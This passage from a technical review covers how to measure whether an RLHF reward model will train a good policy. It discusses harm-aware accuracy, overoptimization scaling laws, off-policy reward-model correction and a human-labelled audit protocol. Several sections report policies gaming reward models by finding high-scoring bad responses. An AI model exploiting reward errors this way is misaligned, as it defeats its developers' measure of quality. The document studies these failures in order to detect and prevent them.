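If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average falls to −0.9. The push on the best response rises to 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, and the push on the mediocre one becomes −0.05, so the policy moves directly towards the best response. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start.

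In this example, the helpful error lowers accuracy from 100% to 70% and reward variance from 0.82 to 0.19, yet the policy moves towards the best response faster, which neither measure would have predicted. The effect of an error therefore depends on which response the reward model scores wrongly, as well as on the overall spread of scores.

Shang and colleagues also observed stalling in a language model. They added two formatting constraints to each prompt and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave one point only if the response met both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the half-point reward could lead the policy to learn only that one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the policy learned both constraints in about half of the runs in the main setting and neither in the rest. Because only the reward changed, the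 experiment isolates the effect of rewarding partly correct responses, but the rewards came from rules rather than a learned reward model.

### Harm-aware accuracy

To use these ideas in evaluation, Shang and colleagues define harm-aware accuracy. It counts a comparison as correct if

highest rejected score < max( chosen score, V̄(x) ),

where V̄(x) is the average score of ten responses that the policy wrote to the same prompt. Suppose the chosen response scores 1.0 and the rejected one 1.5. If the policy's average is 2.0, the mistake doesn't count, because training would push the policy away from both responses. If the average is 1.2, it does count. A prompt offset raises all three numbers equally, so it has no effect on the result.

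They trained four policies with each of 13 reward models, using RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts, and again took ArmoRM as the ground truth. The table shows rank correlations, calculated from their published results, between each accuracy measure and the gain in ground truth score.

| Policy | Accuracy, training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy, training prompts | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
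| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −0.11 | 0.41 | −0.40 |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.89 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

Harm-aware accuracy helped clearly for one policy, somewhat for another, and hardly at all for the other two. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level, so even the best result is only suggestive. For Qwen3 1.7B Base, the two measures were almost identical. That model had no instruction training, and its responses probably scored so low that rejected responses rarely fell below its average.

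Shang and colleagues also tried giving less weight to comparisons between responses that the policy was unlikely to write. This did not consistently help, so errors on unlikely responses are probably not the main reason accuracy predicts so poorly here.

Both measures can miss a reward model's failure, as they did with InternLM2-1.8B. Its accuracy on the training prompts was 82.8%, in the middle of the group. It produced the largest gain of all 13 reward models for OLMo, but it lowered the ground truth score for Llama 3.2 1B by 1.95, while every other reward model raised that score by 0.35 to 0.46. A GPT-4 judge preferred the resulting Llama policy to the starting model in only 0.9% of comparisons. The reward model's harm-aware accuracy for that policy was 85.0%, the same as that of a Skywork reward model that worked well. The policy may have found high-scoring bad responses that did not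 resemble any in the test pairs.

### The test responses are not the policy's

Most benchmark pairs contain responses by other language models, and a reward model can be much more accurate on those than on the policy's own. In Razin and colleagues' first experiment, the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback was 76.2% accurate on UltraFeedback responses but 58.7% accurate on the policy's. The one trained only on the policy's responses was 63.0% accurate on UltraFeedback responses and 66.0% accurate on the policy's. A developer who tested on UltraFeedback would choose the first model because it scored 13 points higher there, although it was 7 points worse on the policy's responses, which training would use. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like the first produced poor policies and tended to cause reward hacking. Those reward models also had lower reward variance, so this result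 does not isolate the effect of accuracy.

The prompts can differ as well. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) divides the mismatch between a reward model's training data and the policy's responses into a prompt component and a policy component. Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a worse predictor than accuracy on the training prompts for all four policies. Other models wrote the responses in both tests, so this drop must come from the different prompts and pairs. When Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase a growing share of their test prompts, accuracy became a worse predictor of PPO results, with a smaller effect on predictions for best-of-n.

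Testing on the policy's own responses does not fully solve the problem. Wen and colleagues found no clear benefit from using responses by the starting model, possibly because the policy's responses change during training and the test covers only the earliest ones.

### Overoptimization

A policy overoptimizes a reward model when the score the model gives its responses keeps rising but their true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with it. They then trained and tested smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimized a policy against each one.

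The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves were close to

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d).

For best-of-n, α is the initial rate of improvement and β describes how quickly errors cancel it. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 responses. At d = 5, the gain is gone. A second reward model with the same α and β = 0.1 would look almost the same at first, but its gold score would peak at 2.5. Accuracy on the starting policy's responses might not reflect this difference.

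Gao and colleagues expected reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs to be equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data. They found weak evidence for this with best-of-1,000 sampling. But all their reward models had the same architecture and were trained to imitate the same gold model.

### Correcting the reward model as the policy moves

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) attributes overoptimization to the change in the policy's responses during training. The reward model is trained on pairs of responses from the starting policy π₁. It usually cannot represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best fit for those pairs. Once the policy has changed to π, a different fit would be better for its responses, and training on more data from π₁ would not find it.

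Their method retrains the reward model on the same pairs and labels, but multiplies the loss for each pair by

w = π(y⁺ | x) π(y⁻ | x) / ( π₁(y⁺ | x) π₁(y⁻ | x) ).

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting one to write each of the two responses in a pair, the pair gets a weight of 9. The retrained reward model should then be more accurate on the kinds of response the policy now writes. The method cannot add information about responses missing from the original pairs.

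Ackermann and colleagues first tested this on a toy task in which the policy chooses a point on a plane and the reward model is a tiny neural network. As the policy moved, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own choices fell quickly, and the true reward rose and then declined. When they retrained the reward model using the weights, it became accurate again around the current policy, and three stages of training brought the policy close to the optimum. This is direct evidence that a change in the policy can lower accuracy, but the setting is far simpler than language.

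For language models, they report how often a gold reward model scored the policy's output higher than a reference response, but not how the trained reward model's accuracy changed.

| Task | Policy | Ordinary training | With two rounds of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
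| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Short chat requests | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chat requests | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The policies improved, but better reward model accuracy may not be the main reason. Each time the method retrains the reward model, it also moves the reference point of the KL penalty to the current policy, which lets the policy move further from where it started. In a separate test with one run per method, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, and moving the reference point without retraining raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one round of retraining and 71.7% with two.

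The weights were also very weak in the language experiments. To limit noise, Ackermann and colleagues used a version of the ratio that cannot exceed 10 and raised it to the power 0.001, so the largest possible weight was about 1.002. Retraining the reward model without weights would show whether they contributed to the improvement, or whether it came from the new reward model having different errors from the one the policy had learned to exploit.

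A reward can also stay reliable while the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a reward on answers by four other language models, then froze it and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B. Over 25,600 of the policy's own answers, the reward's calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. But calibration measures pointwise agreement, so this result does not show that the reward ranked answers to the same prompt well. In some groups of answers, neither reward gave the policy much usable signal.

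### Telling the explanations apart

The training curve can narrow down the cause of a disappointing policy. Low reward variance slows the rise of both the reward model's score and quality. If the score climbs while quality falls, the cause is more likely to be harmful errors in the reward model, which may have been there from the start or appeared as the policy changed.

By this test, low reward variance does not explain the failure that Lai and colleagues observed with RRM-32B, because the reward rose steadily in that run. Determining whether early or later errors explain it would require new judgements of the policy's responses at several points in training.

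## How can the usable part of accuracy be measured for a given reward model?

A developer can sample several responses per prompt from the policy, have people judge them, and check how often the reward model picks the ones they rated higher. This requires no policy training. Control predictors that each lack part of the information then show whether the agreement comes from the responses or from something else in the data.

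### Hold out whole prompts and whole raters

Test prompts should not appear in the reward model's training data, even in slightly altered form. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that HelpSteer2's 519 validation prompts had only 509 different opening messages, ignoring capitalisation and spacing. They therefore kept conversations with the same opening together whenever they split the data. Wang and colleagues used a broader check that counts two prompts as overlapping if they share any seven-word sequence. They note that a reward model cannot memorise the score of a response absent from its training data. But it could still memorise how good the answers to a familiar prompt usually are, which would inflate pooled measures.

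Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for training and testing, because their models did worse on examples from annotators they hadn't been trained on. Holding out both prompts and raters means discarding much of the existing data. If every rater has judged a random sample of prompts and the developer holds out 20% of the prompts and 20% of the raters, 64% of the ratings remain for training and 4% for testing. The developer must discard the other 32%, which pair a training prompt with a test rater or the reverse. Recruiting new raters for the audit avoids this loss.

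### Sample from the policy and collect labels

The responses should come from the policy that the developer plans to train, with the same sampling settings. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) provides a template for this step. It drew eight responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, used each reward model to select one, and compared that response's quality with the average of all eight. The average equals the expected quality of a response chosen at random, without the noise of an actual draw. The paper used two other reward models to judge quality, but an audit should use people if possible.

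Sampling from one policy also removes a bias that Malik and colleagues measured. Reward models slightly favoured responses by the language model they were built from, even after the researchers accounted for differences in training data.

One person should rate all the responses to a prompt, in random order and without knowing their scores. The rater offset then cancels when responses to the same prompt are compared.

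### Calculate four measures

| Measure | Calculation | Result for random scores |
|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt correlation | Subtract each prompt's average from its scores and labels, then correlate what remains | 0 |
| Pairwise accuracy | Share of same-prompt pairs in the right order, with tied scores counted as half right | 50% |
| Top-1 accuracy | Share of prompts for which the highest-scored response also has the highest label, with ties broken at random | 25% for four responses |
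| Recovery | Average gain over random choice, divided by the average gain from a perfect choice | 0% |

Any pooled correlation should appear beside these measures, so that readers can see how far they differ.

Averaging a separate correlation for each prompt is a poor substitute for the first measure. With two responses per prompt, each correlation is either +1 or −1, however small the difference in quality. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* gives the example of a set of translations that are all perfect except for one with a trivial error, which becomes an extreme outlier. The paper instead correlates all within-prompt differences in score with the matching differences in label. If every prompt has the same number of responses, this equals the within-prompt correlation in the table, because the products of each prompt's pairwise differences add up to a fixed multiple of its covariance. One extreme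 label can still distort the result, so the developer should check for outliers.

Tied scores count as half right because a random choice between the two responses would be right half the time. Leaving them out can overstate a reward model's accuracy. Landesberg's main judge agreed with the labels on 67.6% of pairs with untied scores, but its accuracy was only 55.2% when ties counted as half right. Pairs with tied labels can be left out, since neither response is better.

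Recovery should be a ratio of averages over all prompts. Averaging a separate ratio for each prompt would give a lot of weight to prompts whose responses are almost equally good, because their denominators are close to zero.

### Resample prompts to get intervals

The six pairs formed from four responses to one prompt are not independent, so Landesberg resamples whole prompts. In each of 1,000 rounds, Landesberg draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps each prompt's responses together and recalculates every measure. The middle 95% of each measure's results form its interval. To compare two reward models, the developer should use the same draws for both and calculate an interval for the difference.

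With 5,000 prompts, Landesberg's interval for recovery extended about 2 points either way. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of prompts, so 500 similar prompts would give an interval of about 7 points either way, and 24 prompts about 32.

If a few raters supplied most of the labels, the developer should resample raters as well. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each rater's behaviour across items raised the number of raters needed from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

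### Run the controls

*Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti et al., 2024) introduced the sentinel metrics mentioned earlier. The same idea suggests several controls for reward models.

| Control | Pooled correlation | Accuracy on same-prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor with only the prompt | Positive if labels vary predictably by prompt | 50%; anything higher indicates a leak |
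| Predictor with only the response | Often positive | Often above 50%, because some quality is visible without the prompt |
| Predictor with only the rater's identity | Positive if raters have different offsets | 50% if one rater judged both responses |
| Scores permuted within prompts | Falls to the between-prompt contribution | 50% on average |
| Responses paired with wrong prompts | Hard to interpret, because prompt offsets change | Falls if the reward model uses the prompt |

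In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, a sentinel metric that used only the source had a pooled correlation of 0.262 with human scores, ranking 13th of 26, but its within-source correlation was exactly zero. Similarly, a predictor that uses only the prompt gives both responses in a pair the same score, so its accuracy is 50% if ties count as half.

If a coin flip decides which response comes first in each pair, a classifier that sees only the prompt should guess the preferred response's position correctly half the time. Higher accuracy suggests a leak. The file may list preferred responses first for some types of prompt, the same pair may appear in both training and test data, or the prompt field may contain a rater's comment about the answers. A predictor that gives both responses the same score would also get 100% if the file always lists the preferred response first and the scoring program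 resolves ties in favour of the first response. Chance variation is about 3 points either way for 1,000 independent pairs, so 52% would be no cause for concern.

The prompt-only predictor also gives a baseline for pooled correlation. *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) estimated this baseline from experts' ratings of other models' clips for the same prompt, and found that the prompt alone could reach a correlation of 0.08 with musical quality. Five judges that received no audio reached only 0.01 to 0.05, which is within what the prompt alone could explain.

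A baseline of this kind should use a separate set of responses. If it predicts each response's label from the average label of the others in the test set, the prediction depends on which response is left out. With two responses, each would get the other's label, so the baseline would rank every untied pair in the wrong order.

**Response only.** A classifier that sees only the responses shows how much a reward model could achieve without reading the request. Its success does not indicate a leak. In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of descriptions of the emotions in a video. A simple classifier that received only the descriptions' lengths and the names of the models that wrote them had a weighted F1 score of 65.8. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter judge that received the text, video frames and sound scored 66.8. Shuffling the model names lowered the score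 of a classifier that used only those names from 65.5 to 47.3.

Every pair in that dataset compared descriptions from two different authors, so judges could use authorship as a cue. Sampling both responses from one policy removes that cue but leaves length and format as cues. Yang and colleagues also tested judges on the 552 pairs in which people preferred the description from the author that usually lost, and trained judges scored only 20 to 42. Splitting the test pairs by length, as described earlier, serves the same purpose.

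The **rater-only** predictor gives each response its rater's average from earlier ratings, so it needs a separate test with new prompts and raters who appear in those earlier ratings. A positive pooled correlation shows how much of the fit is available without reading any response, as with the shuffled rewards in Raj's experiment. If accuracy on same-prompt pairs is above 50%, different people judged the two responses, and the stricter raters more often judged the worse one.

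The developer can run a permutation test by shuffling each prompt's scores among its responses and recalculating every measure, perhaps 1,000 times. Shuffling preserves the prompt's average score, the spread and the ties, but breaks the link between score and response. The average pooled correlation after shuffling is the between-prompt contribution, which would be about 0.41 of the 0.47 for Landesberg's judge. For the within-prompt measures, the shuffled results show what chance alone would produce. If only 4 of 1,000 shuffles reach the real accuracy, the p-value is (4 + 1) / (1,000 + 1), or about 0.005. A low p-value shows that the reward model can rank responses to some extent, but it may not rank them well enough to be useful.

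For a wrong-prompt control, the developer scores both responses in a pair after the same unrelated prompt, as in Mao and colleagues' test. Suppose accuracy is 70% with the right prompts and 62% with wrong ones. Then 12 of the 20 points above chance do not require the right prompt, though some of those 12 may still reflect real quality. The response-only predictor shows which shortcuts the data allow, and this control tests whether a particular reward model behaves as if it used them.

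Random prompts make a mismatch between prompt and response easy to detect. In *Poolwise*, random prompts lowered ArmoRM's scores by 3.65 standard deviations, while prompts that asked for something else on a related task lowered them by only 1.90. These figures compare the same response under different prompts, so the prompts' offsets can affect them. To check this, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every response with the same polite sentence. Two reward models still scored the sentence highest under the original prompt in 43% and 47% of cases, compared with 25% by chance, so part of their apparent sensitivity to whether the response matched the prompt came from the prompt alone.

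A judge that compares responses side by side also needs to be tested on each pair in both orders, to control for position bias. In the music study, four of the five judges chose the same position both times in 69% to 99% of pairs, even though the clips had been swapped.

### An invented example

In an invented example, two reward models, A and B, each choose among four responses per prompt. Random choice yields an average quality of 0.50, and perfect choice yields 0.80. The correlations are also invented, and the accuracy figures assume normal distributions within prompts.

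| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled correlation | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Pooled correlation after permuting scores within prompts | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 63% | 56% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 41% | 33% |
| Average quality of the chosen response | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Recovery | 40% | 20% |

Model A's recovery is (0.62 − 0.50) / (0.80 − 0.50), or 40%, and model B's is 0.06 / 0.30, or 20%. A developer who looked only at the pooled correlation would choose B and get half the gain A would give. B keeps nearly all of its correlation even when its scores are permuted so that they no longer match the responses, which explains the poor choice. With 500 prompts and intervals of about 7 points either way, the difference in recovery would be clear.

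### Label noise

Raters' mistakes lower a reward model's measured accuracy if they are independent of the model's own mistakes. Suppose the reward model is right on 75% of pairs and the rater on 80%. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 65%. If the reward model learned the raters' biases, the errors are not independent, and the measured accuracy may be too high instead.

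A measured correlation equals the true correlation times the square root of the labels' reliability. *Poolwise* gives 0.62 as one estimate of a single HelpSteer2 rater's reliability, which would reduce a true correlation of 0.50 to a measured 0.39. Averaging three raters would raise reliability to 0.83 and the measured correlation to 0.46. The developer should estimate reliability within prompts, because differences between prompts can make pooled ratings look more reliable. One rater's agreement with the average of the others is also a useful reference level. In the music study, this agreement was 0.61 over all clips but 0.25 among clips by the same music generator.

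Noise also distorts recovery, because the response with the highest label often got there partly through rating error. If four responses are equally good and the labels have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, a "perfect" choice appears to gain 0.21, although the true gain is zero. Choosing the best response with one set of ratings and measuring its quality with another removes this bias, but errors in the first set then make the perfect choice look slightly worse than it is.

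### How many responses, prompts and labels

Four responses to each of 500 prompts require 2,000 ratings, or 3,000 judgements if people compare every pair. Eight responses per prompt require 4,000 ratings or 14,000 pairwise judgements. Wen and colleagues found that extra responses per prompt soon brought little benefit when the number of comparisons was fixed, so four is a reasonable start. But recovery can change with the number of candidates, so a developer who plans to use best-of-16 should test some prompts with 16 responses.

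Labeling more responses once is usually better than labeling fewer responses repeatedly. In budget simulations on emotion labels, *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that in all 15 settings, spreading labels over more items beat concentrating them on fewer. The advantage was clear in 14. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests whether a language model can replace human annotators, needed more items when labels were binary or each item had few annotations. Repeating the labels for perhaps 100 prompts would be enough for a rough estimate of reliability.

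The developer should choose prompts for labelling at random. Landesberg labelled a random tenth of the 5,000 prompts, used a statistical model to predict the remaining labels, and estimated recovery at 23.2%, close to the 21.0% from all labels. The estimate was noisier when prompts were chosen because the judge's top two scores were close.

### What requires a training run

The audit covers only responses that the starting policy is likely to generate. It cannot show how fast the policy will improve with a particular algorithm and KL penalty, whether the policy will find bad responses that score highly, or when quality will start to fall.

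A best-of-n test with a large n can give an early warning. For each of 100 prompts, the developer samples 256 responses and has people compare the highest-scored one with one chosen at random, which takes only 100 comparisons in total. If the highest-scored responses are no better than the random ones, training on the same scores is risky. A good result is less conclusive, because best-of-256 corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 4.5 from the starting policy, and reinforcement learning can go further.

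The developer can answer these questions directly by training the same starting policy with each candidate reward model, using the same prompts and several random seeds. People then judge new responses at several points in training, and the developer repeats the audit on those responses. This shows whether quality is rising and whether the reward model still ranks the policy's current responses correctly.
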